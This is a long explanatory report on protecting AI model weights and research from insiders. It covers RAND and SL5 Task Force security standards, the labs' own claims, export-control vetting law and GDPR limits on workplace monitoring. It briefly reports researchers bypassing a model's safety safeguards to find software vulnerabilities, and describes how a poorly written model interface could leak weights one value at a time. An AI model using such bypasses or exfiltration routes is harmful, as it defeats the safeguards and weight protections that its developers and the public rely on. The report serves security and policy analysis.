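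In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with some board members after an outsider broke in and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the intruder reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, which is limited reassurance if staff discuss model details there. In July 2026 researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached internal systems, including the main code repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to prevent similar attacks.

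Elana Widmann, an OpenAI spokesperson, told Reuters that the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. She said its recent actions showed the security programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". OpenAI has restricted access to sensitive research. It had moved engineers to security work in August, before the discovery.

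The sources are anonymous, and people who warned about security have reason to see any later incident as proof that they were right. Their complaints mostly concerned code, documents and outside attackers, and narrower repository access would not have kept a microphone out of a conference room. The warnings are more relevant to the searches, since a tool that lets any engineer ask about executives' meetings is another form of wide access.

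OpenAI said it had no indication of Alfozan "inappropriately accessing or exfiltrating" model weights, source code or customer data. This is less reassuring for source code, because employees' access is wide enough that they can read a great deal of it without doing anything inappropriate. It is more reassuring for the weights, which OpenAI says it keeps out of the shared repository.

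## Proposed standards for AI labs and what the labs say they do

OpenAI keeps its model weights out of the code repository that most of its engineers can open. Whether that protects the weights well enough depends on who is trying to steal them. Two published schemes are designed to match a lab's protections to the attackers it faces, and both include rules for staff. The labs' own statements are much less specific than these schemes.

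### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines the security levels on which later proposals build. Each level lists the measures a company would probably need to stop a particular type of attacker. To meet one level, a company must also meet all the lower ones. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and two specialists in insider threats.

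| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's rough resources | Main measures for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Basic training, a log of who opens the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Test phishing emails, records of every sensitive action, weights kept only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | An insider-threat programme, approval by more than one person, no direct reading of the weights |
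| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Occasional integrity tests of employees, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Supervised access for everyone, a completely isolated network |

SL3 is the first of RAND's security levels meant to stop insiders. RAND warns that they are among the biggest risks to a company at SL2, where everyone on the relevant development team may access the weights. SL3 covers insiders with few resources beyond their own access, such as a disgruntled employee or senior researcher. Insiders whom an intelligence service has trained and placed in the company have far more help, so only the higher levels are meant to stop them.

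The largest practical change at SL3 is that nobody can read the weights directly, including the people who work with them every day. A researcher sends a request to a service that runs the model and returns the result. To adjust a model, the researcher would use two functions, one that passes data forward through it and one that passes corrections back. Security staff must check these functions closely, because a carelessly written one can leak all the weights. RAND gives the example of code that returns a single weight by its position in the file, which an engineer could run for every position to copy the whole model.

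SL3 also calls for routine sweeps for unauthorised devices, for example monthly, at the places that hold the weights.

RAND's experts largely agreed about security levels 1 and 2 (SL1 and SL2) but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND called its lists of measures benchmarks rather than a complete standard, and concluded in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5.

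### The SL5 Task Force's tiers for staff

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, wants US labs to be able to reach the top security level by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), its first draft standard, adds requirements to a US government catalogue of security controls. The acknowledgements include the heads of security at several AI companies, among them Dane Stuckey of OpenAI, with a note that inclusion doesn't mean endorsement.

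The standard assigns every job a sensitivity level, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the model weights. The company itself grants the clearances for these levels.

| Tier | Vetting | Monitoring | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form, repeated every 18 months at SenL-1 | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality, acknowledgement of monitoring |
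| SenL-3 | The same form, repeated more often | More intensive | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Form plus verified interviews with the employee and referees | More intensive | Giving notice of travel, acknowledging two-person approval |
| SenL-5 | Form and interviews, repeated every 13 months | Close monitoring of work on restricted systems | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

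The disclosure form is a private version of the SF-86, the long questionnaire that applicants for US security clearances complete. The government now asks contractors' staff for a new SF-86 every five years, so even the lowest tier would be checked more than three times as often. A lab with 4,000 staff, 100 of them at SenL-5 and the rest at SenL-1, would rescreen about 2,700 people a year, most of whom would have no access to the weights. Record checks rarely lead to spies, so the interviews at the top two tiers look like a better use of investigators' time than frequent forms for everyone.

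California's ban on non-compete clauses would also make the restrictions after leaving hard to enforce.

The standard relies more on two-person approval. At least one SenL-5 custodian must take part in any operation on the weights, and the standard suggests splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can act alone. Thiergart and colleagues say two-person approval is particularly important because private vetting is weak against sophisticated adversaries. Two authorised people must also be present at all times in secure areas, which the standard calls Red Zones, and anyone below SenL-5 needs an escort who logs what they do.

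The systems that hold the weights sit in a separate "Weight Enclave" inside a network with no outside connection. Only tested and digitally signed code can run there, and the enclave's outgoing connection is too slow to carry the weights out in a useful amount of time. Larger transfers must use encrypted physical media.

The SL5 Task Force doubts that private vetting is enough. Its draft standard calls the SenL tiers the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance and says labs may need government help. The task force updated the standard on 4 June (SL5 Task Force, 2026). A later wording of the screening rule, in *Personnel Screening*, gives labs two options. The first relies on government investigators and gives the strongest assurance, but may require new legislation. The second uses the SenL tiers without government participation. The later wording describes vetting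 at the highest tiers as "an active area of research".

The task force's list of *Open Questions* includes how to screen staff who are not US citizens and whether states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois, would allow the monitoring. Just Security notes that companies in other industries already use written control plans to manage foreign employees' access to export-controlled technology. Another open question is whether certifying its own secure rooms, as the standard allows, gives a company any meaningful assurance.

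Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to close such gaps. Personnel security is one of its five areas of work.

### What the companies say about themselves

The task force states on its project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, that current best practice at leading AI companies does not reach SL5. Some companies may have recently fallen short of SL2 on at least one point. A speaker in *Security*, a 2025 talk on protecting data centres and weights, said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, which RAND rules out at SL2. The speaker named no company and may have been referring to smaller models.

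Anthropic has published more detail than most labs. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported more than 100 security controls, including two-person authorisation for access to the weights and limits on the rate of outgoing traffic. These resemble measures that RAND places at SL3 and SL4. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it promises for more capable models, but the version in force at the time did not require protection against insiders who already had access to the systems that process the weights. Two-person authorisation should prevent theft by these insiders, so Anthropic was building a control against a threat that its policy did not require it to address.

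Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring (article of 24 November 2026, summarised in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs*). It has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles monitoring its own staff.

At OpenAI, turnstiles and "tented spaces" wall off parts of the offices, and private and public meeting rooms are in separate areas with different access rules. Such rules would make it harder to hide a microphone in an executive conference room. The company has hired from the CIA, and since August 2025 its corporate security has been run by Aristedes Mahairas, who was an FBI agent for nearly 24 years. In its statement to the newspaper, OpenAI said only that it takes protection seriously and regards it as a matter of national importance.

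Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a Menlo Park building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need prior approval to visit. Many companies find it difficult to apply the need-to-know rule to senior staff. "Security teams don't have a veto", the recruiter Kathy Lavinder told Reuters in a story published by The Straits Times. RAND's SL4 measures include a security team with the authority to refuse compromises.

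Anthropic's share-offering document, filed with US regulators before its November listing, says the company has been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expects this to continue. It also warns that states and competitors could pressure employees after they join. The filing is better evidence than a comment to a journalist because a company can be sued over false statements in it, but companies also have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk. The sentence about false identities doesn't give the number of applicants or identify them as spies, and some people who apply under a false name want only the salary.

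None of these accounts cites an outside test of the insider controls, and the newspaper relied on a person familiar with each company's plans. Google's controls are better documented publicly because prosecutors described them in the case against Linwei Ding, but his copying shows that a thorough-sounding list of controls is weak evidence that they work.

The job-market tracker Revelio Labs told Reuters that counter-intelligence hiring was new at leading AI companies and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had advertised more explicit roles over the past couple of years. Reuters gave no counts. Most of the salaries were between $200,000 and about $500,000. OpenAI was seeking a senior global security investigator with counter-intelligence skills. Anthropic advertised for a threat-intelligence engineer to track sophisticated adversaries, a job that may have little to do with its own staff.

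These job adverts are good evidence that the companies are worried and willing to spend money, but they don't show much about how well the controls work. Some of the growth may come from companies giving old security jobs more explicit titles.

### The case for removing access first

Some of RAND's experts insisted that a company can't secure its model weights unless it cuts the number of people authorised to access them to the low tens. Others said such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

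The argument for cutting access is that a limit works the same way on everyone. A slow outgoing connection slows data transfers by a loyal engineer and a spy alike, so the company doesn't have to identify the spy or accuse anyone. Malicious insiders are so rare that most monitoring alerts are false alarms, but their rarity doesn't make access limits less effective.

Bandwidth limits suit weights because the files are so large. RAND put the leading models of 2024 in the terabytes. If a model takes up 2 terabytes and the enclave's connection is limited to 10 gigabytes a day, copying the model out would take 200 days. The same connection could carry about 2 billion tokens of text a day, or 500,000 for each of 4,000 employees, so most people who use the model at work would not notice the limit.

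Two-person approval has a similar effect. The table uses Nevo's hypothetical 2 percent chance that any given person would leak. It compares the chance that a group contains one leaker, who could act alone without the rule, with the chance that it contains two.

| People with access | At least one would leak | At least two would leak |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 26% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% |

Cutting the group from 50 to 10 and requiring two people reduces the chance from 64 percent to about 2 percent. The real reduction might be larger, since two dishonest people would also have to find each other without being reported. But it might be smaller, because the calculation treats people as independent, and a foreign service could recruit a pair.

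The second person also has to be willing to refuse. Ding's former intern scanned his badge for him because he asked, and a junior engineer may approve a senior colleague's request just as readily. If requests are frequent, approvers will stop reading them. Limiting access to ten people still requires judging whom to choose, but vetting ten people carefully, with interviews, is much easier than vetting 4,000.

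Models sold over the internet are harder to protect because the copies that serve customers must send out a great deal of data. RAND said that protecting these copies at SL5 needed more research. Its experts also disagreed about limits on output in general. Some thought they were extremely useful and cost little, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate work.

### What limits cost researchers

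The burden of the SL5 standard falls mostly on the people who study the model itself. The standard bans interactive coding inside an enclave, where each program must pass testing before it runs. Researchers trying to understand a model's internal workings often try a small change, look at the result and try another, which would be painfully slow under this rule. Training one model across several sites may be impossible if the sites can exchange large updates only on physical media. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an unresolved problem.

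If 100 researchers each wait ten minutes for approval five times a day, they lose about 83 hours a day in total, or a tenth of their working time. If the company instead approves a safe interface once and lets them use it freely, it avoids nearly all of that delay. RAND recommends such interfaces for this reason, and the SL5 standard lets experiments written by AI models run in sealed environments outside the enclaves without full human review. These designs weaken the claim that security must slow research, but only for work that the interface's designers can anticipate.

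Nobody in this dispute has strong evidence about the total cost. RAND reported that its experts' estimates varied widely. According to press reports, OpenAI's restriction of projects to approved staff frustrated some teams, but those reports give no figures.

### Why labs still watch people

The argument for monitoring is that a company can't lock away some of the assets it needs to protect. A training recipe might fit in 50 kilobytes, so a connection that would take 200 days to transfer a model's weights could transfer the recipe in less than half a second. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that such knowledge is in code, messages, documents and people's heads, and that researchers can't work without it. xAI says Xuechen Li took files that his job allowed him to open.

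Their framework for protecting research knowledge introduces behaviour analytics, data-loss prevention, screening of new hires and spot checks of employees at its third level. The experts they consulted overwhelmingly agreed that insiders and recruitment by foreign services were among the main risks.

But the same experts agreed that the foundation should be compartments, which apply the need-to-know rule project by project. Because compartments limit access, even a planted employee whom nobody suspects can steal only the information available to his own project. The framework acknowledges that such people remain difficult to detect.

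At the fourth and fifth levels, the framework would also control what staff do and say outside work. Staff would have to report relationships, submit social media posts for review and accept strict limits on travel. They would take mandatory holidays, so that colleagues covering for them might notice something wrong. At the fifth level, nobody could work on the most sensitive research from home, and the company would provide living quarters on site. These rules burden every innocent researcher all the time, whereas an alert burdens a few of them briefly. Most of the experts disputed neither the need for strong measures nor the burden, but they disagreed about whether the secrets were worth it.

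That judgement should differ by asset. For model weights, access limits should come first, because they can stop a theft that monitoring would at best record. Staff need access to code and research methods, so there a lab should first separate its projects and then watch for transfers to outside accounts, which would have covered Ding's uploads and Li's alleged ones. Scoring how unusual each person seems should come last, if at all.

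A lab can install monitoring software within months, but secure buildings and chips with the right protections take years to plan. The task force wants labs to start on the slow items now so that they can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. RAND advises companies to complete one level before investing in the next, but makes an exception for measures that take this long. Competition discourages labs from tightening security. A later RAND study of how the US government could promote better security contrasts companies' voluntary commitments with competitive pressures, and a lab whose security measures slow its researchers may lose them to rivals without such measures.

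## Vetting law and the June 2026 order to Anthropic on foreign staff

The US government can also decide who works with a model. On 12 June 2026, without warning, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own employees and lasted 18 days.

### From the letter to the reversal

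Anthropic had released both models, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says officials heard of this through Amazon's chief executive.

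Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get "an individually-validated license" before releasing either model to any country or foreign person, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic received the letter at 5.21pm on a Friday. It had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers worldwide. Just Security reports that it also stopped its foreign employees from using them.

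Nobody had accused those employees of anything. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that the company believed the reason was the bypass. The episode is therefore not evidence about insiders, but it shows how quickly nationality can become the test for access.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but kept the requirement for Fable 5. For four days, Anthropic's foreign staff could lawfully use Mythos 5, which had weaker safeguards, but not Fable 5, which was meant for the public.

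The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Lutnick confirmed this on X, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The settlement covered only those two models, so the government could issue a similar order for the next model.

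### Deemed exports

The letter relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which govern exports of civilian technology with military uses. Under these rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. If an engineer from India reads a controlled design in a San Francisco office, the law treats the company as having sent the design to India.

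The regulations don't count green-card holders, refugees or people with asylum as foreign persons, so the rule mainly affects staff on temporary visas. Two researchers from the same city can have different access rights because one of them has a green card.

Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have followed the deemed-export rule for decades. In June the department made a new claim, that using a model over the internet is an export. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration declined to enforce, had covered model weights but not access to a model. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department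 power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the department lacked it.

Lutnick cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and another to require licences where an item might reach a foreign military-intelligence service. The second power applies to particular countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it against every foreign person. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

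The legal argument matters to staff because a researcher can question a model without touching its weights. If access alone is an export, a lab would need a licence for almost every foreign employee or customer who uses a controlled model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might have to control foreign employees' use of internal tools that pass requests to such a model.

Even without an order like the one in June, a model's answers can be controlled information. Just Security gives the example of testing, before release, whether a model can help someone build a chemical or nuclear weapon. A useful answer gives the tester that information, and if the tester is foreign, the lab may have made an export it couldn't have foreseen.

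### The government's offer of help

A week before the letter, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing threat intelligence and protecting data centres.

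The deadline fell in early October. No agency or lab appears to have announced any vetting help since, though agencies might keep such work quiet. The memorandum doesn't guarantee the help, because it makes everything subject to available funds and creates no right that a company or employee could enforce.

Meanwhile, the labs have brought in former intelligence officials. Constantin reports that Anthropic set up a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA, and that OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, who once ran the National Security Agency. Such officials know what a foreign recruitment attempt looks like, but they can't search government files on a company's behalf.

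Those files are the main reason to want government help, because a commercial background check finds little about someone who recently moved to the United States. But foreign researchers may be wary of that help, since those on visas would be giving their family contacts and travel history to the government that decides whether they can stay in the country. According to Just Security, The Information reported that officials had considered barring foreign employees of US labs from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea from a June executive order after companies objected.

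### Background checks and the right to a copy

A private employer that hires an outside firm to run a background check on someone must follow the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act. The employer must first give the person a separate written notice and get their written permission. Before refusing or dismissing anyone because of the report, it must give them a copy and a summary of their rights. This lets a person correct a mistake, such as being confused with a criminal of the same name, before losing the job.

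Under the federal act, one signature can cover repeated checks if the form makes this clear, so private employers can run a form of continuous vetting. California is stricter. Its Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, which covers outside reports on a person's character, reputation and way of life, requires the employer to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written authorisation and offer a copy of the report. Lawyers commonly advise employers there to get new consent for each report.

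Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. Just Security quotes him as saying "a counterintelligence assessment is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". A real agent would learn from the report which contact or payment had given him away, and his handlers could better prepare the next applicant.

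The California act regulates reports from outside agencies, so a lab whose own staff research an applicant's foreign business ties probably doesn't have to give the applicant a copy of their assessment. The state does require employers who gather court and arrest records themselves to share them, usually within seven days. It doesn't require advance notice when an employer commissions a report because it suspects the person of misconduct. These duties therefore apply mainly to checks of people whom nobody suspects, and most adverse findings in those checks will be about innocent people.

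Just Security suggests that Congress override the California procedure for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs, or that the government keep the secret information and send labs only a recommendation about access. Under the second option, an employee could lose a post over a record that neither he nor his employer had seen, whereas clearance holders receive a written statement of reasons.

Federal law already has a compromise for outside investigations of suspected misconduct at work. The employer doesn't have to give the employee advance notice or a full copy of the report. If it then punishes the employee, it must provide a summary of the findings, but it can withhold the sources. A similar rule for foreign-influence checks would let an innocent applicant answer the claim that he advises a particular company in Shenzhen, without revealing who reported it.

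Credit checks are easier to justify. California restricts them for most jobs but exempts positions with access to trade secrets, and that exemption probably covers most research staff.

### Lie detectors

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting a lie-detector test. It exempts federal agencies, which may also test some contractors' employees for counterintelligence purposes. The government could therefore test some staff at a lab with classified contracts, but the lab couldn't do the testing itself.

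Security firms and drug companies have narrow exceptions, and any employer can use another. An employer investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, may ask an employee to take a test if that person had access to the missing property and the employer has reasonable grounds for suspicion. It must explain those grounds in writing beforehand, and it can't dismiss the employee over the result without other evidence.

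The exception fits the scientific evidence fairly well. The National Research Council found that polygraphs work better for investigating a known event than for general screening. Still, a lab with enough evidence to use the exception usually has logs to examine, and Ding's network history was much more informative than a polygraph would have been.

### Nationality, citizenship and the General Motors settlement

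Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with 15 or more staff to discriminate by national origin. A separate immigration law forbids most employers to discriminate by citizenship status in hiring and firing, but it protects only citizens, many green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum. An engineer on a work visa has no claim under the immigration law, but he can sue under Title VII if a lab refuses to hire him because he is Chinese.

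Employers may treat people differently where a law, regulation or government contract requires it. A lab that bars visa holders from a model under a Commerce order is therefore in a far stronger legal position than one that decides alone to keep Chinese nationals away from its weights. Title VII also has an exception for jobs with security requirements set by statute or executive order, but a company's own policy doesn't qualify.

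In April 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 in civil penalties over an employment check meant to comply with export law. The Justice Department found that the company had required green-card holders to show an unexpired foreign passport as a condition of employment. General Motors had combined its export-control check with the separate check that every US employer makes of a new hire's permission to work. Green-card holders aren't foreign persons under export law, so the company didn't need their passports.

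An AI lab could easily repeat the mistake. If an order like the one in June arrived on a Friday afternoon, the quickest way to list its foreign staff would be to open the files from those permission-to-work checks. A lab would be safer asking everyone the same export question after making the job offer, keeping the answers apart from the hiring records and using them only to decide who needs a licence.

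### Vetting by access and contacts

Companies that handle controlled technology usually manage foreign employees through a technology control plan, which sets out written procedures for who may see what. The Commerce Department expects the plan to have six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Just Security proposes that AI labs adopt these plans and match the depth of vetting to the harm a person's access could do.

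| Access | Proposed vetting |
|---|---|
| Most jobs | Immigration status and a search of government lists |
| Querying unreleased models, or testing them for weapons or hacking ability | A review of substantive contacts with countries of concern |
| Moving raw weights or disabling safeguards | The government's clearance guidelines, a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting |

The phrase "substantive contacts" comes from the rules on arms exports, which don't treat nationality alone as a bar to access. An employer can ask about regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, and business or financial ties. This lets the employer distinguish a researcher who left China as a child from a colleague of any nationality who advises a state-backed company there.

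Just Security also recommends that labs log staff prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a record of opened files doesn't show information that a model generates on demand. The logs would help a company tell the government about an accidental export.

Some cases would still need a licence. Each application covers one person, and the lab must keep that person away from the controlled work until the government decides. Export law exempts some technology for citizens of partner countries but has no comparable exemption for Chinese citizens, and the policy under the arms rules is to refuse them licences. A proposal in Just Security would keep those employees out of tests designed to draw weapons information from a model but let them use the model for other work.

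The plan's middle tier may be much larger than intended. Research staff at a leading lab use unreleased models constantly, so a deeper review of everyone who queries one could cover most of the technical workforce. The review will also flag a researcher whose parents live in Beijing far more often than a colleague from Ohio with the same intentions, because contacts overlap heavily with nationality.

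### The argument for exclusion

Some politicians think vetting isn't enough. Mint reported in October 2026 that some Trump administration officials see the employment of Chinese nationals at AI and technology companies as a national security vulnerability, and allege that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing. Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee have asked the Energy Department to curb Chinese nationals' access to its laboratories, according to IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026). The senators cited more than 5,000 visits in fiscal 2025 and introduced a bill to limit access. They are focused on government laboratories, but the argument applies to companies too.

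The case for a ban rests on more than prejudice. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens and organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and the state can pressure relatives who still live there. Someone who is loyal today could be threatened next year, which no interview can predict. American investigators can't check most of the relevant records, and stolen model weights can't be recovered. A ban also doesn't depend on judging individuals, so a skilled liar can't avoid it by deceiving an interviewer.

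Barring foreign staff would exclude many innocent people for each spy it stopped. Suppose that 1,000 of a lab's 4,000 staff are foreign nationals and that three of its four insiders are among them, making foreign staff nine times as likely as other staff to be insiders. Barring all 1,000 would stop those three, exclude 997 innocent people and leave the fourth insider in place. The monitoring system in the earlier example, with its 1 percent error rate, flagged 40 innocent people, and an investigator could clear them.

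Labs would also lose much of their talent if they excluded foreign nationals. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Many of them are now citizens, so a ban on foreign nationals would remove fewer. But for many of the best researchers, the main alternative is a job in China, and those who take one lawfully bring their knowledge with them.

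### The China Initiative

The United States has already tried a programme focused on one country, the Justice Department's China Initiative, which began in November 2018 to pursue trade-secret theft and economic espionage linked to China. It soon spread to university scientists accused of hiding Chinese positions or funding from the agencies that paid for their research.

The department never published a full list of cases, so MIT Technology Review assembled one in December 2021. It counted 77 cases and 148 people charged, of whom 130 were of Chinese heritage. Forty had pleaded guilty or been convicted. The other 108 weren't all wrongly accused, since some were abroad or awaiting trial. Only 19 of the 77 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, and 23 concerned research integrity, mostly failures to disclose foreign ties.

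Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, was one of the scientists. FBI agents watched him for nearly two years and found no spying. Prosecutors then charged him with concealing a part-time post in Beijing from NASA, which had funded his work. The first jury couldn't agree, and a judge acquitted him in September 2021. By then the university had ended his employment, though it later took him back. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022, a year after his arrest, after Energy Department officials indicated that he didn't have to disclose the links at issue.

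The Justice Department also listed the case of a real spy, Xu Yanjun, under the initiative. Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, tried to obtain jet-engine secrets from GE Aviation by inviting one of its engineers to lecture in China. The company cooperated with the FBI, and agents lured Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him in April 2018, seven months before the initiative began. An American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022. That investigation concerned his approach to a specific engineer, while the inquiry into Hu started from Hu's ties to China.

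Links to Chinese universities were common among scientists, and American universities had encouraged them for years, so they were weak evidence of spying. When forms ask about such links, some people leave them out, and investigators can easily mistake the omissions for concealment. A lab that adopts a long questionnaire for graded vetting needs clear questions and an easy way to correct answers, or it will investigate people for poor record-keeping.

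The China Initiative also harmed people who were never charged. Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two percent didn't feel safe as researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Worried people were probably more likely to answer, so the true shares may be lower. The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran its national security division, said he had found no evidence that bias drove the prosecutions. But he said that grouping them under one label had created a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard when prosecuting people with ties to China.

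### Should foreign staff face extra checks at all?

Opponents of any special vetting can point to this record and to the insiders' backgrounds and motives. Jack Teixeira and Nathan Laatsch were Americans with Top Secret clearances. The judge in Ding's case found that he meant to enrich himself, a motive unrelated to nationality. Limits on access, such as two-person approval, apply to staff of every nationality.

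Extra checks may also discourage a researcher from reporting an approach by a foreign official, who then has a secret to hold over him.

Labs should still address foreign pressure, because the people whom foreign states threaten need help. A lab can ask everyone who handles the weights the same questions about foreign contacts, outside jobs and money, whatever their nationality. It can promise that reporting an approach by a foreign state won't by itself end anyone's access. With about 100 people handling the weights, investigators would have time to ask about each tie instead of just counting ties.

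Asking everyone the same questions can still produce unequal results, so the lab should record how many people of each national origin it refuses and why. If most refusals are based on relatives abroad and almost none on conduct, the lab is in effect selecting by nationality, and its records could be used against it in a discrimination suit.

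## The Amazon warehouse fine and the law on monitoring at work

In Europe, how much of an employee's working day a lab may record depends on why it needs the records. A French case about warehouse workers shows how regulators and judges decide. On 27 December 2023 the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, fined Amazon France Logistique, which runs Amazon's large French warehouses, €32 million, mainly for monitoring its staff too closely. The fine was imposed under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Employee monitoring lessons from CNIL's EUR 32M fine* (2024) put it at 3 percent of Amazon's turnover in France.

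### What the scanners recorded

Warehouse employees used handheld scanners to record items as they stored, picked or packed them. Amazon kept the data from each scan and used it to calculate indicators of each person's quality, productivity and inactivity. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, there were 43 indicators for quality alone. A supervisor could see an employee's latest error, the time of each scan and the number of items scanned in the past hour.

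In *Employee monitoring* (2024), the French regulator CNIL accepted that Amazon's business could justify using scanners but objected to three of the indicators. Amazon appealed to the Council of State, France's highest administrative court.

| Indicator | Trigger | CNIL, 2023 | Council of State, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stow machine gun" | Storing an item less than 1.25 seconds after the last one | Unlawful, because it monitors storage work to the second | Lawful, because it finds likely errors and sets no pace |
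| Idle time | Scanner inactive for ten minutes or more | Unlawful, because staff may have to justify any pause | Lawful, because it ignores short pauses and legal breaks |
| Latency | Gaps of one to ten minutes | Unlawful, for the same reason | Lawful, because it covers only the minutes around breaks |

Amazon kept all the data and indicators on every employee and temporary worker for 31 days. The CNIL considered how little data would achieve each of the company's purposes. A supervisor can use live data to help a struggling worker or move someone to a busier task. Weekly totals are enough for appraisals, training and work schedules. None of these purposes requires a month of individual scans.

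The company also did not properly inform temporary workers until April 2020, and it did not tell staff and visitors enough about its cameras. Several people used the camera software through one shared account with a weak password, which made it hard to trace who had viewed the footage. A lab whose security staff can read researchers' prompts needs individual accounts and a log of every search so that it can trace who has viewed them.

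### The appeal

The Council of State cut the fine to €15 million on 23 December 2025, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*. The Council upheld the finding on retention and called the breach "serious negligence". Enforcement Tracker, a database of fines, gives an error in setting the amount as the only reason for the reduction, but PPC Land quotes what the ruling said about the indicators.

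The court and the CNIL applied the same test but disagreed about how intrusive the indicators were. The CNIL considered them constant surveillance, while the court found that they were triggered only in narrow circumstances. Amazon had already scaled back its monitoring further than the court required. In January 2024, it said it was switching off the fast-scan indicator and raising the idle-time threshold to 30 minutes, KTVZ reported.

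Amazon lost on retention because the GDPR makes the employer prove that it needs the data, and Amazon could not show why it had to keep each indicator for 31 days. A lab that keeps everything in case it becomes useful would have the same difficulty.

### Why security logs may come out differently

Employers in Europe seldom rely on consent to monitor staff, because an employee can't easily refuse. They usually rely on a "legitimate interest", which requires them to show a real need, collect only the data it requires, and weigh it against the employee's privacy. The same test applies to a warehouse scanner and to data-loss prevention software at an AI lab, but the results can differ.

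The clearest difference between monitoring for productivity and monitoring for security is how long the records stay useful. A supervisor needs the record of a slow afternoon for only a few days, whereas Google found Linwei Ding's first uploads 19 months after he made them. If Google had kept its network records for only 31 days, it would have found that month's upload when it searched in December 2023 but missed the 1,255 earlier documents. The CNIL's own 2021 recommendation on security logs generally accepts keeping them for six months to a year, and longer where an organisation can justify it.

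That argument covers only records that help to find or prove a theft, such as a list of transfers to outside accounts. A count of keystrokes hardly helps with either. If managers use login times from the security system to rank researchers by hours worked, the lab is tracking productivity and needs a separate justification.

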